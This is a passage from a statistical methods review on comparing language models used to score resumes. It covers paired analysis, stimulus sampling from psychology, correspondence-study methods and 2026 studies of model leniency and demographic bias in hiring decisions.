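$$G = \frac{0.41}{0.41 + 25.1/80} = 0.57, \qquad \Phi = \frac{0.41}{0.41 + (74.5 + 25.1)/80} = 0.25$$

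$G$ is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between models when they all answer the same tasks. $\Phi$ is the corresponding share when a score is interpreted on its own, so getting easy or hard tasks by chance counts as error. Researchers often look for a value of at least 0.8. Hallucination scores did better but still fell below this level, with a $G$ of 0.765 and a $\Phi$ of 0.663.

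Even with pairing, Tang and colleagues could separate only 3.3% of the pairs. They estimate that 80 paired tasks would reveal a gap in imagination scores of 0.041, on a scale from 0 to 1, four times out of five. Without pairing, the gap would have to be 0.069 to be found as often. Many of the other 1,599 pairs may differ by less than 0.041, so the failure to separate them is no reason to call them equal.

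Pairing scores by question does not always change the conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects. An ANOVA that ignored which question each score came from gave an F of 2.90 (p = 0.013), and one that matched the scores by question gave 4.45 (p = 0.0005). But when the models were compared two at a time, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly whether or not the scores were matched, and only three of those five did after a correction for multiple tests.

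Mandujano Reyes also tried matching scores by subject only, which left the standard error of a gap at 1.57 percentage points, close to the unpaired figure. Matching by the exact question lowered it to 1.30. By the same logic, if two models score different resumes, using resumes for the same kind of job does little to lower the standard error.

Inputs do not always account for most of the variance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models from different companies rated 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts. Averaged over 13 measures, differences between transcripts accounted for 34% of the variance, differences between models for 33%, and the remainder, including the interaction between the two, for 32%. The share from transcripts was 74% for sentiment but 13% for integrity. With such large model effects and so many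 transcripts, even an unpaired test would be very unlikely to miss the typical gap between two models' averages.

To compare these cases, the table gives the correlation $\rho$ and the resulting ratio of standard errors, calculated from the published variances and F values above.

| Scores | $\rho$ | Unpaired standard error ÷ paired |
|---|---|---|
| Invented resume example | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| Imagination scores (Tang and colleagues) | 0.75 | 2.0 |
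| Ratings of transcripts, average of 13 measures (Boustanifar and Mansouri) | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Typical right-or-wrong test, one answer per question (Wang) | about 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Exam questions (Mandujano Reyes) | 0.35 | 1.2 |

A pool of resumes that ranged from hopeless to excellent would probably belong near the top of the table, while ten similar candidates would not. In the middle rows, pairing helps about as much as doubling the number of inputs. A large gap between models would be visible even without pairing. Differences between inputs are mainly likely to hide a gap that is small compared with them.

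Small gaps are common, however. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, two sets of open-ended prompts whose answers other models score, Anand found that differences between the tested systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores. Anand also found that neither pairing nor extra prompts can reduce the error that arises when the scoring model favours one system on every prompt, because this error doesn't vary between prompts. With a single model scoring from 0 to 5, the smallest detectable difference stayed between 0.40 and 1.09 points even with unlimited prompts. The median improvement that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28.

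Pairing would not remove a shift that affects a whole chat, the suspected problem in the resume experiment, for the same reason.

### Cancellation

Suppose half the resumes in a pool emphasise internships and half emphasise product analysis. Model 1 gives every internship resume 70 and every other resume 60, and model 2 does the reverse. Model 1 scores half the candidates 10 points higher than model 2 does and the rest 10 points lower, so both models average 65. If the employer shortlists everyone who scores above 65, each model's shortlist contains half the pool, and no candidate is on both.

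Pairing does not solve this problem, because the differences between the models' scores are +10 for half the resumes and −10 for the others. They average zero, and a paired analysis only measures that average more precisely. If call-to-call noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the paired standard error is about 2.5 points with 20 resumes and 0.3 with 1,000. With 1,000 resumes, an equivalence test with a margin of one point would correctly find the averages equivalent, even though the two shortlists would have nobody in common.

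Equal averages also depend on the mix of inputs. If 80% of the resumes emphasised internships, model 1 would average 6 points more than model 2, although neither model had changed how it scored any candidate. An employer who finds equal averages on one pool of applicants therefore can't assume they will be equal on the next.

### Dilution

Suppose the models differ by 20 points on the tenth of resumes that contain, say, a career break, and agree on the rest. The overall gap is a tenth of 20, or 2 points. That figure is correct as an average, but it understates the gap for applicants with career breaks.

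Dilution can also turn an obvious difference into a non-significant one. In a test of 20 resumes, two would have career breaks. With the same call-to-call noise as before and one call per resume, the gap for those two alone is 20 points and the noise in it is 3 points, a ratio of 6.7. Adding the other 18 resumes reduces the average gap to 2 points, with a paired standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap is only 1.2 times its standard error.

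That calculation is fair only if the evaluator chose to examine career breaks before seeing the scores. Out of 20 resumes, the two with the largest score gaps will always look striking, and choosing them afterwards reliably produces a false difference.

In benchmarks, the inputs that dilute a gap between models are usually questions that every model gets right. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve were right on 143 questions and all were wrong on 5, so more than a third of the test could not separate any two models. A 2-point gap over the whole test is therefore a 3.1-point gap over the other 258 questions. Just 134 questions, a third of the total, accounted for 69% of the test's power to tell pairs of models apart.

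Older benchmarks can have few questions that separate models well. Most differences between models show up on questions that between 10% and 90% of models answer correctly. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) reports that such questions made up 24%, 18% and 12% of three established tests of financial reasoning.

Two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a materials-science benchmark that current models have nearly mastered, but were 18.7 points apart on the harder questions of *FrontierMat* (2026). Some of that gap may exist because the new test covers different skills, not only because it has fewer easy questions. Either way, the 0.1-point difference on MaScQA was no evidence that the two models were interchangeable.

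### Telling the three apart

Evaluators can tell swamping, cancellation and dilution apart by looking at the difference between two models' scores on every input. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes this argument for AI systems that write software, noting that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, from a few large reversals, or from each system solving tasks that the other fails. Someone choosing between the systems would act differently in each case.

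For the invented examples above, with one call per resume, the lists would look like this:

| | Average difference | Standard deviation of the differences | Shape of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamping | 5 | 7.1 | One cluster around 5 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 10.9 | Two clusters, near +10 and −10 |
| Dilution | 2 | 7.3 | Most near 0, a few near 20 |
| Models that really agree | 0 | 4.2 | One cluster around 0 |

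The last row is the benchmark for the others. Call-to-call noise with a standard deviation of 3 points produces differences with a standard deviation of $3\sqrt2$, or 4.2, even when two models give each resume the same score on average. A wider spread suggests that the models really disagree about particular inputs. The evaluator has to measure the noise with repeated calls on the same input to know what spread to expect from noise alone.

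Swamping and dilution give almost the same standard deviation here, so telling them apart requires looking at the shape of the list. In practice, though, the clusters will overlap, several mechanisms can operate at once, and ten inputs will rarely show a clear shape.

Swamping cannot explain the resume experiment's result when no company was named, because the varied resumes added no scatter. The averages alone cannot show whether cancellation, dilution or neither occurred.

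### Giving each model different inputs

Scores can be paired only if the models were tested on the same inputs. When an evaluator gives each model its own random set, differences between inputs add noise to the measured gap, and the unpaired formula is correct. Later analysis cannot remove this noise, because it comes from the design of the test.

In Wang's analogy, one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap would be stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both students had taken the same exam.

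In the resume example, if the two models were equally generous but each scored a different set of 20 resumes, their average scores would still differ by 5 or more points in about a third of such tests. If both scored the same 20 resumes, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one test in 500. Using separate sets can hide a real gap just as easily, when the harsher model happens to get the stronger resumes.

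In an earlier version of Tang and colleagues' benchmark, 89% of the prompts were each answered by only one model, so a difference between two models' averages could have come from the prompts. They redesigned the test so that every model received the same 80 prompts.

Published results often give only averages, so readers can't run a paired analysis, which needs the score for each question. Miller notes that an analyst can still compare two reported averages with the unpaired formula, even if each company used a different random subset of the questions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes software that offers both analyses, with a warning that the unpaired one gives wider intervals and less power.

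Two inputs with the same label can still differ. Jarmak reviewed a planned experiment and found that one system would have received an altered version of each software project while the other received the original. The task names matched, but subtracting the scores would not have removed the effect of task difficulty, because the two systems would have been attempting different tasks.

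## Evidence from psychology and hiring field experiments on using a single input

If models differ greatly on copies of one resume but hardly at all on ten varied resumes, the large gap may be an artifact of that one resume rather than a real difference that the varied resumes hid. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over conclusions drawn from a handful of words, faces or stories. Economists who send made-up resumes to employers similarly debate how much their results depend on the particular resumes they wrote.

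### The error in a single-input test

When two models score the same resume, the gap between their average scores combines the difference in their model effects, the difference in their interactions with that resume, and noise. Scoring the resume more times reduces only the noise.

In the earlier example, the standard deviations were 4 points for the interaction and 3 for the noise. Twenty calls per model on one resume give the gap a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 9/20}$, or 0.95 points, which looks precise, but the gap varies from one resume to another with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 16}$, or 5.7 points.

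The table shows how often an evaluator would wrongly report a general difference if they compared the gap on one resume with the noise alone, using p < 0.05 as the threshold.

| Calls per model | Standard error from noise | Reports a difference when the models' true averages are equal | Reports model 2 as higher when model 1's true average is 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 53% | 7% |
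| 20 | 0.95 | 75% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.42 | 88% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 19% |

Both errors become more common as the number of calls increases. The test correctly detects that the models score this resume differently, as almost any two models will, but it is a mistake to assume that the difference holds for other resumes.

### Words, faces and witnesses

Suppose a psychologist times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, to learn which kind of word people read faster. The usual analysis finds each person's average time for nouns and for verbs, and tests whether the difference is consistent across people. It treats the people as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger population, but the words as a fixed factor, meaning the only words of interest. Herbert Clark criticized this practice in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because a result that holds for new readers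 of the same 40 words may fail for 40 new words.

In a hypothetical experiment, 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Nouns and verbs take equally long to read on average, but reading times for words of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and the noun-verb difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The choice of words then shifts the measured difference by about $\sqrt{2 \times 400/20}$, or 6.3 milliseconds. The usual analysis accounts only for the variation from the choice of people, which is $40/\sqrt{50}$, or 5.7 milliseconds. The psychologist would wrongly find a difference in 19% of such experiments instead of the intended 5%, and in 59% with 500 people.

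In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976), the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that the problem extends well beyond words. A stimulus is whatever participants respond to, psychology's equivalent of an input. Under realistic conditions, false-positive rates often exceed 50%. Judd and colleagues recommend mixed models, which estimate variation between participants and between stimuli together.

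Clark's own remedy was to run the test once over people, giving $F_1$, and once over words, giving $F_2$, and then combine them:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

Values of 6 and 5 would each be significant in an experiment of this size, but their combined value of 2.7 would not. Forster and Dickinson found that the combined test is very conservative when the words vary little, so it can miss real differences. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that the critique had a profound effect on research into language and memory. However, Judd and colleagues found that social and cognitive psychologists still seldom allowed for the choice of stimuli.

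Social psychology experiments have often used just one example of each category, such as one man and one woman. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that such an experiment effectively has a sample size of one, however many people take part. In their best example, mock jurors in several studies watched either a child or an adult give the same scripted testimony. Some studies found the child less credible, some more credible, and others found no difference. Each study used only one or two witnesses of each age.

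Wells and two other colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses, with seven jurors rating each one. Credibility varied far more within an age group than between age groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

Comparing one child witness with one adult witness can also reverse the true difference, which Wells and Windschitl call diametrical error. Suppose adults are generally more credible, but the top half of the children covers the same range as the bottom half of the adults. A random child will then be more credible than a random adult 10.7% of the time, or nearly 23% if the overlap is 71%. Adding jurors only makes the reversed result more likely to reach significance, just as extra calls do in the last column of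 the table above. Using two witnesses per group is not much safer. Even if children and adults don't differ in credibility, there is a one-in-three chance that both children will outrank both adults or the reverse.

Wells and Windschitl argue that even a very large effect can come from the quirks of one stimulus, though some researchers claim otherwise. They give the example of comparing the most credible child with the least credible adult, which would produce a huge effect even if children and adults were equally credible on average. The 22-point gap on the copied resume could likewise come from the quirks of that resume.

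Wells and Windschitl also found that experts often overlook the problem. They emailed psychologists and students a description of a fictional study and asked them to point out any flaws. In the study, one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. About 8% of the faculty members who replied objected that there was only one of each when the description called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", compared with 63% when it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Readers might similarly be more likely to notice that a model comparison used only one resume if the result is written as "GPT scored resume 7 lower than Gemini did" rather than "GPT is harsher than Gemini".

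Comparing two models on one shared resume is less of a problem than the child witness case. Both models see the same resume, so its quality cannot explain a gap between them, and the only doubt is whether the gap extends to other resumes. Wells and Windschitl say the same of experiments that show one face in every condition. The problem is as serious as in the child witness case when an evaluator compares kinds of resumes using one example of each. For instance, a test of whether a model penalises career breaks might use one resume that has a break and an unrelated one that doesn't.

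Repeating an experiment with the same stimuli will not reveal errors caused by those stimuli. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) gives the example of the "risky shift", the finding that people make riskier decisions in groups than alone. Almost all the research on it used a single set of stimuli, which later proved highly unrepresentative. Westfall and colleagues therefore recommend that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them.

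### Whether the average is the right target

Adding stimuli does not always help. If an employer wants to know only how two models score three particular finalists, those three are the whole population, and variation among other resumes is irrelevant. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (2012), a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, argues more generally that whether to treat stimuli as fixed or random depends on what the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

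In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025) go further and dispute the goal of Clark and later critics, who want to know whether the average effect would hold for stimuli the researcher left out. Simonsohn and colleagues instead focus on whether the chosen stimuli have an effect for the reason the hypothesis gives. They argue that five to ten stimuli can be enough to test this if the researcher selects them systematically and then examines the result for each one.

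*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) shows how an average can hide opposite effects, using an experiment in which 105 students picked partners from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. The original paper reported that pose did not affect the choice of Black partners, whom the students picked 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But they picked one of these men 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and 13% when it was expansive. Pose had a significant effect for about half of the Black partners, and these effects cancelled out in the average, as the opposite preferences of two models can.

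Simonsohn adds that, ignoring direction, the average effect of pose was slightly larger for Black partners (12.7 percentage points) than for white ones (11.0). This is weaker evidence than the number of individually significant effects, because an average that ignores direction will be greater than zero by chance alone.

Checking each stimulus can also expose a flaw in the experiment. In another experiment that Simonsohn re-examined, people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing, and they accepted it more readily when the wrongdoing was intentional. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself. Respondents may have wanted to get him help rather than see him punished.

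An evaluator of models may need both approaches. An employer who wants to know which model will shortlist more applicants needs the average over a representative sample of resumes, which five hand-picked ones would estimate poorly. To find out why the models differ, the employer would do better to read the resumes on which they differ most, then test the suspected cause on new resumes.

### Randomising fictitious resumes

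In a correspondence study, economists test for discrimination by sending employers made-up applications that differ in, say, the race suggested by the applicant's name, and counting the replies. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) re-analyses a well-known correspondence study by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in which 9.65% of resumes with white-sounding names received callbacks, about 3 percentage points more than those with Black-sounding names.

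Randomly assigning names makes the comparison fair for the resumes the researchers wrote, but it does not show that the result would hold for other resumes. In *Computerizing audit studies*, Lahey and Beasley (2009) identify two major concerns, template bias, where a result depends on the resume template, and bias from the experimenters. Their remedy is to have a computer vary the content. A researcher enters a general template and the characteristics that can go into it, and their program, the Resume Randomizer, generates resumes from them. The US National Bureau of Economic Research distributes the program.

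*Do black lives matter to employers?* (2022) used this program to study how employers treat former police officers. For each month, city and combination of race and sex, the researchers generated 100 batches of two resumes, one for a former police officer and one for a former firefighter or code enforcement officer. They chose a batch at random for each job, so an odd detail in one resume would affect only about one in a hundred applications for that profile.

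Randomisation helps only with the parts of a resume that the researcher varies. If every version describes a mid-career applicant to the same kind of job, the result may apply only to such applicants. Lahey and Beasley discuss the problem of using too few templates again in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*.

### How resume quality can create or hide discrimination

Heckman and Siegelman raised a different objection in 1993. The resume quality a researcher chooses can create or hide a gap in callbacks, even if two groups have identical resumes and employers consider the groups equally productive on average.

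Employers respond only to applicants who seem good enough, but a resume shows only part of an applicant's quality, so they have to guess the rest. Suppose they believe that the unseen part has the same average in two groups but varies more in one of them. An applicant with a weak resume is good enough only if the unseen part is very good, which is more likely in the more varied group, so employers favor that group. When resumes are strong, they favor the other group, because an applicant then falls short only if the unseen part is very bad, and that is also more likely in the more varied group.

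In the example below, the unseen part has a standard deviation of 1.5 in the more varied group and 1 in the less varied group. The first column gives the resume's quality relative to the employer's threshold. In the last column, the employer discriminates by subtracting 0.5 from every member of the less varied group.

| Resume quality | Callbacks, more varied group | Callbacks, less varied group, no discrimination | Callbacks, less varied group, with discrimination |
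|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 16% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| +1 | 75% | 84% | 69% |
| +1.5 | 84% | 93% | 84% |

Without discrimination, a researcher who sent only weak resumes (−1) would find a 9-point gap against the less varied group, and one who sent only strong resumes (+1) would find a 9-point gap in that group's favour. With discrimination, a researcher who sent only resumes at +1.5 would find no gap. Sending thousands more applications of the same quality would not correct any of these results.

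Neumark's solution is to send resumes of different quality. If the unseen part of quality varies more in one group, the visible part has less influence on who passes the threshold, so a better resume raises that group's callback rate less. Comparing the size of this effect between the groups shows how much the spread of unseen quality differs.

The table has enough information to do this by hand. Each callback rate converts to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Between quality −1 and +1, this number rises by 1.33 for the more varied group (from −0.67 to +0.67) and by 2 for the less varied group with discrimination (from −1.5 to +0.5). The ratio of these rises, 2/1.33, is 1.5, which is the true ratio of the standard deviations. The more varied group has a 50% chance of a callback at quality 0 and the other group at quality 0.5, so the employer's penalty is 0.5.

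Neumark's method works only if employers use a threshold, applicants' unseen qualities follow a normal curve, and employers value a given resume improvement equally for Black and white applicants. The last condition is the most doubtful. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better resumes raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Under Neumark's method, the smaller rise is a sign that unseen qualities vary more among Black applicants. Employers might instead give Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which would itself be a form of discrimination.

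Neumark used several applicant qualifications to partly check whether only the spread differs. If so, every qualification should have a weaker effect for Black applicants, by the same proportion. The tests did not reject that pattern (p-values from 0.17 to 0.62), but a non-significant result gives it only limited support.

In the ordinary analysis, Black applicants had a disadvantage of 3.0 percentage points. In Neumark's main analyses, the part due to employers valuing Black applicants less was 5.4 to 8.6 points, and the difference in spread offset much of it. This suggests that the original study understated discrimination. But the correction made the estimate less precise. The standard error rose from under 1 point to about 4, and the estimated difference in spread was not statistically significant. In hiring data on younger and older men, the correction removed the evidence of age discrimination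 in some cases.

### What carries over to comparing models

The threshold problem also arises when an evaluator counts shortlisted candidates. Suppose two models give normally distributed scores with an average of 60, but the standard deviation is 15 points for the first model and 10 for the second. With a cutoff of 70, the first model shortlists 25% of candidates and the second 16%, so the first looks more lenient. With a cutoff of 50, they shortlist 75% and 84%, so the first looks harsher. Comparing the scores themselves avoids this reversal. Neumark notes that discrimination is easier to identify in outcomes such as price quotes, which have no threshold.

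Hiring experiments are difficult partly because an employer who received the same resume 20 times would notice, so researchers cannot easily separate an employer's lasting reaction to a resume from a passing one. Repetition can also affect results in psychology experiments, since a reader who has just seen a word will probably read it faster the next time. Researchers who audit language models with fictitious resumes can run tests that would be impossible with employers. They can submit the same resume repeatedly in new chats, measure the noise, and then change one detail and submit it again.

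Psychologists and economists also usually treat the participants or employers they study as a sample from a larger population. But an employer choosing between three models wants to know about those three, so the models are fixed and only the resumes are a sample.

Repeated calls help, but they can't replace more resumes. Westfall and colleagues point out that when a study has few stimuli, even an infinite number of participants typically leaves some chance of missing a real effect. The same is true of repeated calls. If the true gap in the invented example is 5 points, a paired test on ten resumes with one call each would detect it about 51% of the time. Unlimited calls on those ten resumes would raise that to only 70%, while 20 resumes with one call each would raise it to 85%.

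## Larger resume-screening experiments

Each average in the 2025 study that reported false convergence came from only ten scores. In 2026, six research teams tested between 4 and 18 models on far larger sets of applicants, from about a hundred to tens of thousands. The models did not generally converge. Some stayed much more lenient than others over hundreds or thousands of resumes, even when they ranked the candidates in nearly the same order.

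### The six designs

Two studies looked for discrimination by changing details that should not matter. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used 6,006 entry-level US job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models answered yes or no when asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used a generated, anonymous resume for each of 100 Singapore job descriptions. Each resume had 40 more versions, with added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggest a gender and one of four ethnic groups. Eighteen models judged the 4,100 resumes.

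Two other studies tested whether models recognise the better candidate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) started with resumes that met every requirement of a job, then removed or added one to three relevant qualifications, so one resume in each pair was better by design. Nine models chose a resume from each pair or abstained. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had six small open models score 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations, with each candidate's resume written in five ways.

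The last two teams repeated their calls to the models. Roy and colleagues had four models score each of their 210 resumes 20 times. The resumes were 15 versions of one baseline resume for each of 14 jobs. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, based on the CV, the letter or both. The team ran everything four times, which produced 414,000 scores.

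| Study | Models | Material | Crossed? | Repeated calls | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 48,048 applicants | Yes | No | Reported for every model |
| Tan and colleagues | 18 | 4,100 resumes | Yes | Only in a small check | Group results mostly averaged over models |
| Castleman and colleagues | 9 | Resume pairs for 186 job descriptions | Yes | None reported, but three prompt wordings | Reported, mostly averaged over jobs |
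| Chen and Xiao | 6 | 505 resumes for 102 candidates | Yes | None reported | Reported for every model |
| Roy and colleagues | 4 | 210 resumes | Yes | 20 | Reported for every model |
| Pagan and colleagues | 9 | 500 CVs and 5,500 letters | Yes | 4 | Reported, with agreement between models |

With a crossed design, an analyst can compare two models' decisions applicant by applicant, but most of the published results are totals for each model. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 called back 46% of Gao and colleagues' applicants and DeepSeek-V3.1 called back 44%. With those totals, the two models could have disagreed about anywhere from 2% to 90% of the applicants.

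### Leniency and group bias

Leniency is the model effect: how generously a model treats candidates on average. Group bias is a difference in how one model treats two groups of equally qualified candidates. Adding ten points to every score a model gives would make it more lenient but no more biased. If every model favoured the same group by the same amount, that preference would be part of the input effect. If models favour a group by different amounts, the difference is part of the model-by-input interaction.

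The table gives Gao and colleagues' results, from the most lenient model to the harshest. A positive gap favours white-sounding names. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of pairs in which only one applicant got a callback.

| Model | Callback rate | Gap, white minus Black (points) | Pairs with split decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% |
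| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% |
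| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |

A model's leniency says almost nothing about its racial gap. The four models with no statistically detectable gap called back 78%, 52%, 25% and 13% of applicants. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini-2.5-flash were about equally lenient, but Llama's gap was eight times as large. Among the 13 models released in 2024 or later, the correlation between callback rate and gap is −0.06. (GPT-oss-120b's callback rate is doubtful, because it was 45% in the gender part of the same study, but the correlation is close to zero with either figure.)

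Convergence on one kind of group bias is also weak evidence of convergence on another. Claude 3 Haiku had no detectable racial gap, but it favoured women by 5.8 percentage points, the largest gender gap of any model tested.

Averaging over models would have hidden the main finding. The 14 racial gaps average −0.6 points, which looks like a slight preference for Black-sounding names, while GPT-3.5-turbo clearly favoured white-sounding ones. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo was their only model from 2023.

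A model's leniency can still affect how large its bias looks when the outcome is yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone, rejecting about 10% of the applicants with Black-sounding names and 8% of the others. That is a gap of only 2 points in callbacks, but it makes the rejection rate for applicants with Black-sounding names about a quarter higher.

A large sample also makes a finding of no difference more informative. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 95% confidence interval for the racial gap runs from −0.48 to +0.21 points, which makes a gap of even one point implausible. The 2025 study used ten resumes, so its results were compatible with a much wider range of gaps.

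### Different leniency, similar rankings

Pagan and colleagues measured both leniency and ranking. On CVs alone, GPT-4o-mini gave an average score of 4.40 on a 10-point scale and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 2.42, so a gap of about 2 points remained after averaging over 500 different CVs. Call-to-call noise cannot explain the gap, because the standard deviation between runs on the same CV was only 0.25 points for a typical model.

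Yet the nine models ranked the candidates for each job in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Part of this agreement comes from how the team chose the candidates. Half were a good match for the job and half were a moderate match. Models that agreed only on which candidates belonged in each half would have a correlation of 0.75. The rest must come from agreement on the order of candidates within each half.

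An employer who interviews the ten highest-scoring candidates would thus get similar lists from most of these models, but one who interviews everyone above a fixed score would not. With both documents available, GPT-4o-mini gave the well-matched candidates an average of 7.10, a strong match under the scoring guide. The average over all nine models was 4.83, which corresponds to relevant background but insufficient experience.

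The models also shared some preferences about writing. When they saw only the cover letters, their rankings of the eleven letters for the same candidate had an average correlation of 0.63. All nine disfavoured the letters from two small models that applicants can run on their own computers. When the models also saw the CV, the correlation fell to 0.27. Pagan and colleagues attribute the drop to the CV, which supplied most of the information, so the letter mattered less. Noise probably also contributed. The most favoured writer's advantage shrank from 0.45 points to 0.12, while the average of four runs still had a typical error of about 0.15. Rankings based on such small differences would vary between models even if their preferences were identical.

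Some preferences were specific to individual models. When shown both the letter and the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates, and GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 points above, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. The documents shown also affected which model had the weakest overall preferences between writers. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the strongest when it saw only letters, but the weakest when it also saw CVs. DeepSeek V3.2's preferences grew stronger when the CV was added. An employer who screened with both documents but had tested the models on letters alone could easily have ruled out Gemini 3.5 Flash by mistake.

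### How the outcome measure changes the picture

Tan and colleagues tested the same resumes in two ways. In direct comparison, a model chose between a resume with added personal details and the same resume without them. Since the details were irrelevant to the job, each version should win half the time. In score-and-shortlist, the model gave each resume its own score from 1 to 100, and the team counted how often each group's resumes received the top score for the job. Ideally, all 41 versions would tie.

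The average deviation, on a scale from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst possible), was 0.201 for direct comparison and 0.702 for score-and-shortlist. This means that the average win rate in direct comparison was about 10 percentage points away from 50%, and that only about 30% of the resumes in score-and-shortlist reached the top score. However, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was nearly the same in both settings, at 6.5 and 6.3 percentage points.

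The larger deviation in the second setting is weak evidence of greater bias, because an exact tie among 41 scores is a very strict standard. A model that added one point at random to 30% of otherwise identical scores would leave the other 70% below the top, giving it a deviation of 0.70 without favouring any group. The measure also ignores leniency, so a model that gave everyone 90 and one that gave everyone 40 would both have a deviation of zero.

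Models that match on one measure can differ on the other. Averaged over both settings, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the same gap between groups, 0.075, but deviations of 0.828 and 0.338. The gap ranged from 0.031 for Llama-4-Maverick to 0.120 for Gemma-3-12B, with Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.037), GPT-5.2 (0.063), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.091) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.109) in between.

Even the gap between groups is hard to compare across models, because the models give top scores at different rates. In score-and-shortlist, 67% of resumes reached the top score with Mistral Small and only 11% with Qwen3-8B. Mistral looks more biased in absolute terms, with a gap of 8.5 points to Qwen's 3.6, but Qwen's gap was more than twice as large relative to those rates.

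The models Roy and colleagues tested likewise looked similar in their average scores but different in their yes-or-no decisions. When the team removed three required qualifications from the resume, each of the four models gave lower average scores in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. But the share of yes decisions fell in only 2 jobs for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 5 for MiniMax-M3, compared with 11 for GPT-OSS-120B and 12 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For a backend engineer's job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted the weakened resume every time.

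### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Castleman and colleagues knew which candidate in each pair was better, so they could measure accuracy. In the table below, the second and third columns are averages over several jobs and over resumes that two models generated. The remaining columns cover only software engineering, and the last one uses real resumes from Reddit, which the team edited to control the qualifications.

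| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Same, three apart | Better candidate chosen, software jobs | Equal candidates left undecided, software jobs | Better candidate chosen, real resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 94% | 98% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 94% | 99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 97% | 89% | 75% | 90% |
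| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 96% | 37% | 81% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 90% | 90% | 83% |
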